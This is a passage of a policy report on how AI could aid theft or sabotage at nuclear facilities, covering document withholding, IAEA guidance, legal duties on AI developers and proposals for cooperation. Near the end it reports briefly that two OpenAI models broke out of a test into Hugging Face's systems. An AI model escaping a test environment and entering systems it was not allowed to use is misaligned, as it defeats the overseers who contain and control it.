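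Courts settle disputes about the exemptions. In 1974 a court refused to order the NRC's predecessor to give opponents of a planned reactor detailed information about plant security, because releasing it could help saboteurs. In 2003 another court let a federal agency withhold maps of the areas that would flood if two large dams were breached.

The regulator has wide discretion over information that the law neither requires nor forbids it to publish. Operators can ask the regulator to withhold parts of their submissions, and they control their own websites and publicity material.

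The first decision to publish matters most, because Cyr and Reyes found that withholding information is hard to defend once it is widely available. They made an exception for "practically obscure" information, such as once-public material that now survives only in little-known journals. AI may weaken this exception. If a model can find an obscure article in seconds, a court might decide that the article is readily available and that an agency can no longer withhold the same facts.

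Disclosure rules also differ between countries. The IAEA draft notes that in some states a classification mark does not automatically exempt a document from disclosure, and that environmental law may require publication of sensitive details. One country may therefore publish details about a type of reactor that another keeps secret.

### The case for openness

The NRC's staff argued for openness even as they proposed new restrictions. In *Withholding Sensitive Unclassified Information Concerning Nuclear Power Reactors from Public Disclosure*, Reyes (2004) explained that American law gives the public a right to take part in licensing and oversight, and that people need information about a plant's design and operation to do so meaningfully. Most documents about reactors concern how a plant works, not how guards protect it. Reyes added that strict controls on design information could reduce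 safety if they led a plant's staff to share less with one another.

A dispute over the Catawba nuclear plant shows how public records can help outsiders. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) was supporting a local environmental group in a case about using mixed-oxide fuel there. In an October 2004 letter now in the NRC's files, UCS wrote that the applicant had changed its security plan without telling the group, although the rules of the case required it to. Edwin Lyman of UCS found out because the covering letter was in the NRC's online library. The secret plan was not attached, so outsiders could learn of the change without seeing details of the plant's defences.

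Local people also need information to protect themselves. Cyr and Reyes give the example of evacuation routes, which might help terrorists but are of little use in an emergency if residents do not know them. A community asked to accept a new reactor has a similar claim to see the emergency plan and environmental findings, since it cannot give informed consent without them.

Secrecy can also obstruct research. The NRC set up the task force partly because of difficulties over how much the National Academy of Sciences could publish from its study of spent fuel safety and security. Cyr and Reyes recommended that future contracts state the limits on disclosure before the work begins. This would protect sensitive details and let researchers decline projects whose results they could not publish.

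### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction point out that an attacker needs to obtain a document only once, and that few members of the public need a detailed drawing of a building. In the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2004), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan argued that no law required the agency to volunteer sensitive information that could help an adversary, and that it should not do so.

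Language models strengthen the case for restricting this information. NTI expects securing sensitive information to become more important because AI systems can process open sources quickly. In 2004, Reyes described withholding information as a hurdle whose effectiveness depends on the attacker's education and knowledge. A model that explains a technical document to a novice lowers that hurdle.

The two sides agree about the most sensitive material. UCS supports withholding information that could help someone sabotage a plant, and the NRC has never proposed hiding where reactors are. They disagree mainly about engineering, fire-safety and emergency documents, which are useful for checking safety but might also help an attacker.

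### What the NRC withdrew after September 2001

The NRC has twice withdrawn a large collection of public records for security reasons. NRC's *Update on Web Site and ADAMS Review* (2001), a staff announcement of 4 October, reported that the agency was removing emergency plans and books of information on individual plants from its website and from ADAMS, its online library. The agency acknowledged that people could still get these documents on microfiche or paper around the country, but it would no longer make them "conveniently available".

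A week later the NRC shut down its whole website. It restored the site after about another week and kept reviewing the material that had been on it. According to an NRC presentation to librarians, staff checked document requests and monitored the use of collections in the public reading room during the shutdown, and calls and emails from the public doubled. Public Citizen (2001), a consumer group, "strenuously" objected to the closure. Other groups wanted the agency to stop making rules and licensing decisions until the site returned. The NRC also noted internally at the time that outside websites, including some with private aerial photographs, held more potentially sensitive information than its own site.

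From 2002 the agency withheld information that would give a terrorist a "clear and significant benefit". In May 2004 the commissioners broadened the test to information that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" in an attack, which covers far more documents.

On 25 October 2004 the NRC closed the online library again, along with its electronic hearing files. Route Fifty's *NRC yanks online docket amid terror concerns* (2004) reported that the closure followed media reports that terrorists could use the library to help steal radioactive material. The agency had already purged more than 1,000 documents after 2001, and activists had alerted it to some sensitive items that remained. Nextgov's *National security concerns at issue* (2004) reported that watchdog groups criticised the closure. UCS argued that the agency should remove the sensitive documents and leave the rest online. The NRC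 replied that it had no immediate way to block only the suspect ones.

The NRC restored access mostly in stages. On 8 November it reopened access to reactor documents that included 102 proposed licence amendments, according to NRC records. More reactor documents followed in December. At the end of that month, it restored files on two proposed uranium enrichment plants after redacting the sensitive parts (NRC, 2004). Ordinary web access to the library returned on 4 February 2005, more than three months after the closure (NRC, 2005).

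The guidance that the commissioners approved in November 2004 is still the basis for decisions about reactors, according to NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors*, although the agency periodically updates the examples. NRC's *Withholding Criteria*, a set of slides, gives the general pattern:

| Usually released | Usually withheld |
|---|---|
| Location and general design | Detailed layout drawings |
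| Traditional licensing information without detailed layouts | Current plant configurations and vulnerabilities |
| General risk information | Information about security and threats |

Critics feared that the new secrecy would spread. In February 2005 the NRC proposed widening the category of Safeguards Information. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, opposed the expansion in a public comment (POGO 2005), and OMB Watch, an open-government group, called the proposal "extremely vague". UCS's *Senseless Deprivation* later accused the agency of withholding hundreds of fire-protection documents that plant owners had not asked it to withhold and its staff had not reviewed for sensitivity.

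The way the NRC screened documents gave them reason for this fear. Cyr and Reyes explain that when staff found sensitive content in a document, they usually kept the whole document out of the library. If someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, staff had to review it line by line and release everything that no exemption covered. Much harmless text therefore stayed hidden until someone knew to ask for it.

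Nobody can tell from this record whether the withdrawals prevented an attack. It does show that a hurried review is unreliable, since the NRC had to repeat its review three years later, and outsiders reading the files were among those who noticed the remaining problems. The harm to the public is easier to see. People went months without full access, and the withdrawals led to a lasting dispute over safety documents. A regulator that reacted the same way to each new AI model would cause this harm repeatedly.

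### The IAEA's guidance

Under international guidance, states should decide in advance what information is sensitive, which is better than closing a library in an emergency. The IAEA's *Security of Nuclear Information* (2015), or NSS 23-G, helps states identify, classify and protect sensitive information. The IAEA has been revising the guide since at least March 2022, the date of its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2022), and the current draft dates from September 2025.

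The most relevant change concerns combined information. *Why Nuclear Security Needs Information Security*, a conference paper by StJohn-Green and a co-author, argues that the 2015 guide did not address aggregation or inference in a structured way. The guide concentrated on locking up documents, which gives little protection if an adversary can reconstruct the contents from other sources. The paper presents frontier AI as a reason for the change but cites Case Lackner and Kara for this, so it is not separate evidence about what models can do.

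Under the draft, a collection of individually harmless items may be sensitive if the relationship between them would help an adversary. National authorities would consider issuing guidance on how to review conference presentations, web posts and technical specifications before publication. Organisations would, if possible, send all requests for sensitive information through one office, so that different employees do not separately release information that is sensitive when combined.

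The IAEA also warns that excessive classification wastes money and can conflict with transparency policies, and that withholding design information can create engineering risks. It wants states to set a default period for reviewing classifications, since information can become more or less sensitive over time.

A regulator that adopted the draft guide would have good reason to look for dangerous combinations among thousands of documents, but the draft does not explain how to find them. It acknowledges that the person who assesses a document may not see how an adversary could use it.

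### What restriction cannot remove

Withdrawing a document does not remove the copies kept by libraries, campaign groups and web archives, and a model that has already trained on the document may retain some of its contents. The IAEA draft warns that stricter classification may be impossible or ineffective once information has spread widely.

The regulator never controlled much of the useful information, such as the satellite images that private companies sell. Case Lackner and Kara point out that documents about one facility may reveal important details about another of the same design. An operator that keeps its drawings secret therefore depends on every owner of a similar plant to do the same, and some of those owners may be in countries with broader disclosure laws.

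Restricting public information is much better at preventing an inference that requires several documents than at hiding a fact that appears in many of them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a regulator has a 90 per cent chance of finding and removing any given document. If five documents each reveal the same detail, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. With 20 such documents it is 88 per cent. But if an attacker can infer the detail only by combining five documents, the regulator needs to remove just one of them, and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding even if it looks for only that one.

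New information is also easier to protect than old. A regulator can still restrict detailed drawings of an unbuilt reactor, or information about the current state of a plant under repair, but it can do little about a building whose plans have been public for 40 years. Reyes observed that when information is already public, revising the security programme may be better than trying to hide the information. An operator could move or reinforce the exposed equipment, or change a routine that outsiders know.

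### Testing documents before release

A regulator or operator could use AI to judge what a new document would add to the public record. Security specialists would first list, in confidence, the details of the site that should stay secret. They would then give the existing public record to a model on an isolated computer and ask it to infer those kinds of details. Finally, they would repeat the test with the new document and compare the results.

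Suppose the list has 20 details. If the model infers 4 of them without the document and 5 with it, publishing the document adds little, and the specialists can look for the passage responsible. If the number rises from 4 to 12, they have good reason to redact the document and test it again. If the model already infers 12 without the document, withholding it will not help much, and the operator should assume that attackers could know those details. The specialists should also count wrong answers, because 12 correct inferences are much less useful to an attacker who cannot tell them apart from 100 false ones.

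This method can find combinations of details across documents, which a reviewer reading one document at a time would miss. It could also reduce secrecy, because if a model marks the few sensitive lines in a long report, staff can publish the rest. In 2004, Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield urged NRC staff to draft documents so that they could disclose as much as possible. Testing a draft this way before publication would show staff which details to move to a separate annex.

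A later model might still infer more from the same record, and the regulator cannot take back a published document. Regulators would need to test again when much better models appear, and leave a margin of safety for details whose disclosure could have severe consequences. They would also have to protect the test results, because these would show what the public record reveals. There is no clear public evidence that any nuclear regulator tests documents this way.

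### Supervised access to full versions

Some readers need more than a redacted copy. In NRC hearings, the parties can sometimes see withheld documents under a protective order that limits what they may do with the information. A regulator could give similar access to independent engineers, university researchers and representatives of local communities. After a background check proportionate to the material's sensitivity, they would read the full version in a supervised room or on a monitored system.

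Letting approved outsiders read restricted information preserves much of the value of public scrutiny, since a few competent critics may find a safety problem that thousands of other readers would miss. But a community representative who discovers a danger may not be free to explain it to neighbours. The regulator also chooses whom to approve, and might exclude its most persistent critics. An independent panel could decide applications for access and hear appeals, and the rules could guarantee approved readers the right to publish their conclusions after a check for sensitive details.

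Supervised access works only for people who know what to request. Lyman found the Catawba letter in an open library, though no one had told him that the security plan had changed. A regulator that withholds more documents could still make such discoveries possible by publishing a complete index that lists each document's date, author and general subject, and the reason for withholding it. In a few cases even the title would reveal too much, but for most documents the index would let outsiders see that something had changed and ask about it.

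## Who has the access, knowledge and authority for each measure

The organisation that could carry out a measure against AI-enabled misuse often lacks information or powers that another organisation has. Few measures are as simple as publishing an index of withheld nuclear documents, which a nuclear regulator can do alone because it holds the documents, knows why it withheld them and has the legal power to release a list.

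An actor needs access, knowledge and authority to carry out a measure. Access is the ability to observe or change whatever the measure works on, such as a model's training data, a customer's conversations or a vault door. Knowledge is understanding the threat well enough to decide what to block or strengthen. Authority is the right to act, which can come from ownership, a contract or the law.

An actor needs all three of access, knowledge and authority to implement a measure. Anthropic had access to conversations with Claude and authority over its own service, but it needed the NNSA's knowledge to build the nuclear classifier. A security researcher who finds a flaw in a plant's network may have the access and knowledge to repair it but lacks the authority, so the operator would treat an uninvited repair as a break-in.

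Knowledge is the easiest to pass on, since experts can often derive a general warning sign from secret information. A company can grant access by contract, as Anthropic did when it let government testers see its classifier scores. Authority over another organisation is the hardest to obtain because it usually requires a new law. It helps to identify which of the three is missing before proposing a remedy, since regular meetings do little for an agency without legal powers, and an agency that does not know what to look for gains little from new ones.

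Money and staff matter too. The European Union's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the EU gained new powers over AI models in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But even a small team can at least deal with the worst cases if it has access, knowledge and authority. Without any one of these, a team may be unable to act at all, however large it is.

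In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that there was substantial uncertainty about which industry was best placed to add further protection. The best-placed industry differs by measure.

| Measure | Who can carry it out | What they need from others | Who can compel them (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The developer that pretrains the model | Descriptions of sensitive subjects and documents | The EU's AI Office can demand that a developer reduce a serious risk, but no law prescribes filtering |
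| Refusal training and unlearning | The developer, or anyone who adapts an open-weight model | Test questions, and experts to mark the answers | The AI Office for developers; in practice nobody for private users |
| Classifiers and account monitoring | Whoever runs the model: a developer, cloud host or other business | Warning signs from nuclear specialists; customer details from resellers | The AI Office for developers; few rules reach a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model |
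| Limits on who may use a model | The developer or host | Confirmation that a customer's work is genuine | The US government, through export controls; the AI Office, for sales in the EU |
| Tests for nuclear misuse | The developer, AI security institutes, the NNSA | The testers need the model, and the developer needs their expertise | The AI Office; American and British testers depend largely on companies' consent |
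| Reporting a suspicious user | The developer or host | Someone in government who can pass the warning on | Courts can order a company to hand over records, but the main AI laws require no early warning |
| Guards, barriers and isolated control systems | The operator | The state's threat assessment; findings about new models | The nuclear regulator |
| Staff vetting and procedures against deception | The operator | Police and intelligence records; reports from suppliers | The nuclear regulator |
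| Updating the design basis threat | The regulator or another state authority | Intelligence, and evidence of what models can do | The national government and legislature |
| Withholding sensitive documents | The regulator and operators | An analysis of what a model could combine | Legislators and courts |
| International guidance and peer reviews | The IAEA | Agreement from member states, and an invitation for each review | The IAEA's member states |
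| Exchanging threat information among AI companies | The Frontier Model Forum and its members | Realistic scenarios from nuclear specialists | Nobody |

For site protection, the last column lists a regulator that already licenses and inspects the operator, but for most of the AI measures it lists one European office whose powers are a few months old. Legislators carry out none of the measures, but only they can grant authority where that column lists none.

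Companies that host models are among the hardest actors to reach. A host that runs an open-weight model has the access and authority that the developer gave up by releasing the weights, but it may know nothing about nuclear threats and have little reason to learn. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosts, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for wider, risk-based customer checks. Microsoft's support carries some weight because the company sells access to models through its own cloud and would have to make those checks.

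The NNSA provides knowledge in most of these arrangements. It has authority over security at US weapons complex sites, and it helps other countries secure or remove nuclear material. It does not regulate commercial nuclear power plants, which the NRC oversees, and it cannot order an AI company to change a model.

AI security institutes can test models but have little power to require it. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the law, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, a "power to stop" and statutory powers for model access. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had recently asked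 its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. A developer or a foreign government might share less with testers who answer to politicians.

IAEA safeguards inspectors have no right to test a plant's guards or computer defences. The agency has much general knowledge of nuclear security, but its role there is advisory and it has almost no power to compel action.

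### An example: AI-written messages to plant staff

An attacker could use a model to write convincing messages to employees of a nuclear plant, posing as a supplier or a manager and asking for a document or a small favour. The Frontier Model Forum adds that an attacker could send false messages or data during a security event to confuse responders.

The AI developer can see an attacker's requests if the attacker uses its service. It can train its model not to impersonate a real official, and look for accounts that write to many employees of one plant under different names. If it finds one, it can ban the account and tell the authorities.

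The text itself gives the developer little evidence of misuse. A message that asks an engineer to confirm a delivery date contains no nuclear knowledge, and genuine suppliers write such messages every day. The developer does not know who the plant's suppliers are and cannot see whether anyone sent the message or answered it. It sees nothing if the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

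The plant's operator has access to the staff an attacker must deceive. It can filter incoming mail, require staff to confirm unusual requests through a known contact, and limit what one employee can release. A hypothetical example shows why that limit matters. If 500 employees each have a 1 per cent chance of being fooled, the chance that at least one is fooled is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3 per cent. Training that halved each person's chance would reduce this only to 91.8 per cent. If a second employee, with an independent 1 per cent chance of being fooled, had to approve every such request, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts would fall to 4.9 per cent.

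But the operator usually cannot tell who wrote a message or which model they used. It cannot search a supplier's mail or stop the attacker from trying another plant, and it may not know that the newest models can carry on a long, fluent technical correspondence.

The regulator can require every plant it licenses to have a confirmation procedure, and can test that procedure during inspections. When one plant reports an attempt, the regulator can warn the others. It cannot watch each plant's mail as it arrives or order an AI company to investigate an account. Its authority also normally ends at the border, although the attacker and the AI company may both be abroad.

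European law now offers some help in identifying such messages. According to Gao (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark their output in a machine-readable way since August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Gao also reports that OpenAI's marking tools had been extended to audio and that the company planned to add text later. Marks are easiest to remove from plain text, because anyone can reword it, so a plant would be unwise to trust a message just because it has no mark.

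The developer and the operator each see part of the attack, but it is hard to combine what they see. If the operator reports a message to the police, the police may not know which of many AI companies to ask about it. A developer that spots a suspicious account may have no contact at the plant. A national contact point that took reports from both could compare dates, names and wording. Neither would have to disclose much, because the operator could pass on the message without its security plan and the developer could pass on the account's activity without other customers' data.

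### AI duties in force in December 2026

Many of the commitments that governments and companies cite are voluntary, and some of the binding ones have not yet taken effect.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with stricter rules for the most capable | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Binding and enforceable |
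| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | Follow detailed steps that help to show compliance with the Act | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Enacted; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
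| Bills before the US Congress | Frontier developers | Standards, testing and powers to block models | Not law |
| White House Joint Commitment | Six US companies | Independent audits and internal controls | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments of 2024 | Companies that signed | Set risk thresholds and stop if they cannot stay below them | Voluntary |
| Amended physical protection convention | States that have joined | Protect material and facilities; criminalise theft and sabotage | Binding |
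| UN Security Council Resolution 1540 | All UN members | Keep nuclear weapons and related material from non-state groups | Binding |
| National nuclear licence | Operators | Meet the state's security requirements | Binding and enforceable |
| IAEA security recommendations | States that choose to use them | Follow common guidance | Advisory, unless a state makes it law |

The EU has the strongest AI law. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a developer to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model's availability and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026,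 three weeks after gaining the power to do so.

The EU's rules also fit the theft and sabotage problem fairly well. A framework template by METR (2025) describes systemic risks as ones that could foreseeably cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or security, among other things. A major release from a reactor would clearly qualify. The template's four main categories, which match the EU code's, are cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code's CBRN category covers attacks and accidents as well as weapons, and its cyber category mentions critical infrastructure. A developer could still satisfy the code with a thorough biological assessment and a brief nuclear one, unless the AI Office asked for more.

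SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million. The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in one of a few specified ways. These ways include giving expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, and carrying out a cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight.

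That definition leaves out much of the nuclear threat. Someone who used a model to plan the theft of nuclear material would be directing it, so the rule on unsupervised cyber-attacks would not apply, and a theft is only a step towards a weapon. Lawyers could argue over whether a sabotaged reactor counts as a radiological weapon. The law also excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form. The danger to nuclear facilities often comes from combining public documents that nobody has published together, and it is unclear under the law whether the exclusion covers such a combination.

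SB 53 mainly requires a developer to follow its own framework. If that framework sets no nuclear threshold, California has little to enforce on nuclear misuse. Because laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a reference, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses those of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, some adapted from nuclear power. Ziosi and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

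New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, closely follows SB 53 but shortens the usual incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Developers will probably use one document to meet several of these laws. METR (2025) based a later version of its template mainly on the EU code and secondarily on SB 53, but warns that the template may not fully comply with either.

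None of these laws clearly requires a developer to warn a nuclear facility before an attack. SB 53 requires developers to report harm that has already happened and certain failures of control over the model. A "serious incident" under the EU Act involves actual harm, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that bans a user for planning sabotage may decide to tell the police, but neither reporting rule was written for that situation.

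The US federal government still relies on voluntary arrangements. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. On 3 December the companies and the government's task force agreed on the first deadlines for what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls a nonbinding accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The announcements so far do not require the auditors to have any knowledge of nuclear security.

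Congress could take stronger measures, such as creating a new regulator with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create one in the Commerce Department.

- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set binding standards. It would also make developers liable for certain harm that their models cause to others.
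- The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model, and would rely on independent organisations for testing.
- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent testers but would set no binding federal safety standards.

Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have created a duty of care and overridden state AI laws. The three later proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

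The Seoul commitments are older and weaker but apply more widely. Sixteen companies, including one from China, were the first to sign them, in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Case Lackner and Kara cite the commitments as evidence that developers are motivated to take responsibility for safety. A public promise is some evidence of motivation, but each company chose its own thresholds and faces no penalty for exceeding them.

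### Nuclear duties in force in December 2026

International nuclear law puts duties on states, which then have to impose them on operators. The amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires each party to have security laws and an authority to enforce them. It leaves most of the detail to the state, and no international inspector checks the result.

Under the convention, a party that learns of a credible threat of sabotage in another country must decide how to inform that country as soon as possible. If an American developer told the US government that a user was planning to attack a plant abroad, the government would have a treaty duty to consider passing the warning on. This depends on the developer reporting the user, which it has no matching duty to do.

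Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council adopted in 2004, applies to every state, including the roughly 60 UN members that have not joined the amended convention. States must have "appropriate effective" laws to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear weapons, and must account for and protect related materials. A committee collects national reports and matches countries with offers of help, but it has no inspectors. Each state largely decides for itself what counts as "effective".

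The resolution predates frontier AI, but parts of it could apply to AI models. Its duty to control "related materials" covers technology on national export-control lists. If a government listed a model's parameters because of their use in weapons work, the resolution would require that government to control them. The Council also called on states to inform industry of its obligations, which a government could read as a reason to brief AI companies.

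The national licence sets an operator's most precise duties. An operator may run a plant only if it meets the regulator's security requirements. The regulator can inspect the plant, order changes, impose penalties and, in the worst case, close it. IAEA recommendations bind an operator only through these national requirements.

A nuclear operator must defend against the threat its state describes, but no nuclear rule requires AI developers to supply evidence for that description. AI law may require a developer to assess nuclear risks, without requiring operators or nuclear regulators to tell it what matters for that assessment.

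### Proposals to connect the two sides

The informal meetings that Case Lackner and Kara recommend would be the easiest step. Civil society groups with close links to both fields would organise them, and the agenda would cover ways to use AI for security as well as the risks. Such meetings are cheap, and the 2025 workshops showed that people would come. However, only those who attend would learn from them, and a company could hear about a serious problem and do nothing.

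Through its nuclear workstream, the Frontier Model Forum plans to develop shared threat models with governments and civil society, design tests that use no sensitive information, and create more opportunities to exchange information. The shared tests would be the most useful, because a small developer without nuclear contacts could run them. The Forum draws on the expertise of its members, which have been large American companies, so the workstream has little direct influence over the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models. Its members also fund the work and would have to bear the cost of any AI safeguard it recommended.

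The Asilomar Process is broader. On 8 and 9 April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre that also co-founded the VCDNP, brought more than 100 experts to the Asilomar conference grounds in California. They came from universities, governments, national laboratories and AI companies. On 18 June the organisers published seven principles, which Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, set out:

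1. AI must protect human survival and never weaken the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. The governance of AI must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to anticipate risks, and should assess new abilities before release.
5. Monitoring and verification that use AI must be responsible and ethical.
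6. The governance of AI must include all parts of the world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The seventh principle is the most relevant to theft and sabotage. It calls for "active resilience" against AI-enhanced physical and cyber-attacks on facilities but does not specify who is responsible for it. The fourth principle is clearer about who should act, and adds that companies' legal and financial obligations should reflect the priority of preventing extinction. The conference secretariat adopted the principles after the discussions, so they do not commit the companies or governments whose staff attended.

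*AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' own article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, goes further than their principles. It proposes a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would jointly decide which new abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. Herzog and colleagues reason that companies may notice an ability first but need weapons experts to judge whether it creates a real danger. The forum would combine the companies' access with the experts' knowledge, but it would still need a way to make a company accept a limit on a profitable model. Herzog and colleagues note that the industry has often stopped short of accepting such limits.

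International agreement would be one way, but recent experience is discouraging. Herzog and colleagues report that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on AI in nuclear command and control, which is a separate subject from facility security. At the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, specific wording on AI-related nuclear risks was dropped before the final draft document.

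*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US proposal from November, relies on government authority. NIST, the US standards agency, would work with the Energy Department's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI models, each with required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities.

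The proposal bases its scale partly on the Energy Department's three hazard categories for its nuclear facilities. A facility belongs in the highest category if an uncontrolled release could cause significant harm beyond the site, in the middle one if the harm could spread across the site, and in the lowest if it would stay close to the source. Analysts assign the category largely by the type and amount of radioactive material, before accounting for safety systems.

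Nuclear security's practice of assessing the hazard before the protection is worth copying for AI. It would mean testing a model with its safeguards switched off, assigning it a hazard level, and only then asking whether the safeguards are adequate. AISI's cyber tests already work partly this way. Hazard is much harder to measure for a model than for a kilogram of plutonium, though, because a model can do more when someone gives it better tools or instructions. Its level could therefore change without any change to the model itself.

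The hazard scale would bring the national laboratories' knowledge into the rules for AI companies, and the examiners would provide the access that those laboratories lack. The section on liability concerns AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, and the proposal does not specify a comparable penalty for cases where a commercial model helped a saboteur. A model's hazard level would not protect a plant unless the examiners also told operators and regulators what the model could do.

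An earlier paper, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), deals more directly with events after release. It classes civilian nuclear power, aviation, some life-science research and frontier AI development as "security-critical" sectors, and argues for a legal duty to report AI incidents that threaten national security. If that duty included serious attempts as well as completed harm, it would apply when a developer bans a user for planning an attack.

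### Voluntary cooperation or legal duties

Voluntary cooperation can begin more quickly than legal enforcement. Six companies signed the White House commitment in September, and on 3 December they and the government's task force agreed on a first deadline for the end of that month. The EU Act entered into force in August 2024, and its broader enforcement began two years later, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, the government could order an emergency halt almost at once, but most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and several generations of models can appear in that time.

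People may also speak more freely when they can't be punished for it. A plant manager who admits a weakness to a regulator could face a penalty, but risks only embarrassment when telling an AI company in an informal meeting. The nuclear classifier, the best joint safeguard so far, came from a voluntary partnership, so its builders could change their method after each test without waiting for a rule to change.

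Supporters of legal duties answer that companies can leave voluntary schemes and that the most reluctant ones never join. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow". The coalition wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. The White House's dispute with Anthropic over military use gives another reason for a legal basis, since it put a partnership on nuclear safety in doubt.

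Voluntary systems can also leave outsiders with little information to check. In another letter that month, published by ARI (2026), advocates asked President Trump to release the confidential voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier models. Some secrecy is reasonable for tests of models' nuclear capabilities, but it is harder to justify for the rules on which companies take part and what happens after a bad result.

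In Europe, access to information seems to be a weak point even where a law exists. In July 2026, shortly before the AI Office could enforce its rules, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post. The AI Office has since opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Member states have been slower, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact.

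Large companies no longer oppose all legal duties. Microsoft argues that government testing of the most advanced models before release should be mandatory. It notes that governments' expertise and sensitive data are especially valuable for these tests. This is particularly true for tests related to nuclear weapons. Established companies could benefit from such rules if they are expensive for smaller rivals, but those companies could also no longer decline testing.

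A law cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and a country can rarely enforce its rules against a developer with no business there. A badly written law could also reduce cooperation, for example by punishing reported failures so heavily that companies stop looking for them. Regulators in the nuclear and aviation industries have long had to balance penalties against the need for honest reports.

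Informal meetings are better for explaining what a new model can do or why a particular question is worrying, because the answers change often and no statute could list them all. Legal duties are better where one refusal can defeat the whole effort. A developer should not be free to stop qualified government experts from testing a model with serious nuclear or cyber abilities. A developer or host that finds a credible plan to attack a nuclear facility should have to report it promptly to a national contact point, and the law should protect it if an honest report turns out to be wrong.

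That reporting duty would be narrow enough to enforce and would need no secret list of facility weaknesses. Governments would have to define what counts as credible, since a low threshold would overwhelm the contact point with reports about harmless users such as novelists and students. They would also have to name someone who can reach an operator at night. The convention on physical protection already gives its parties a way to pass sabotage warnings between countries.
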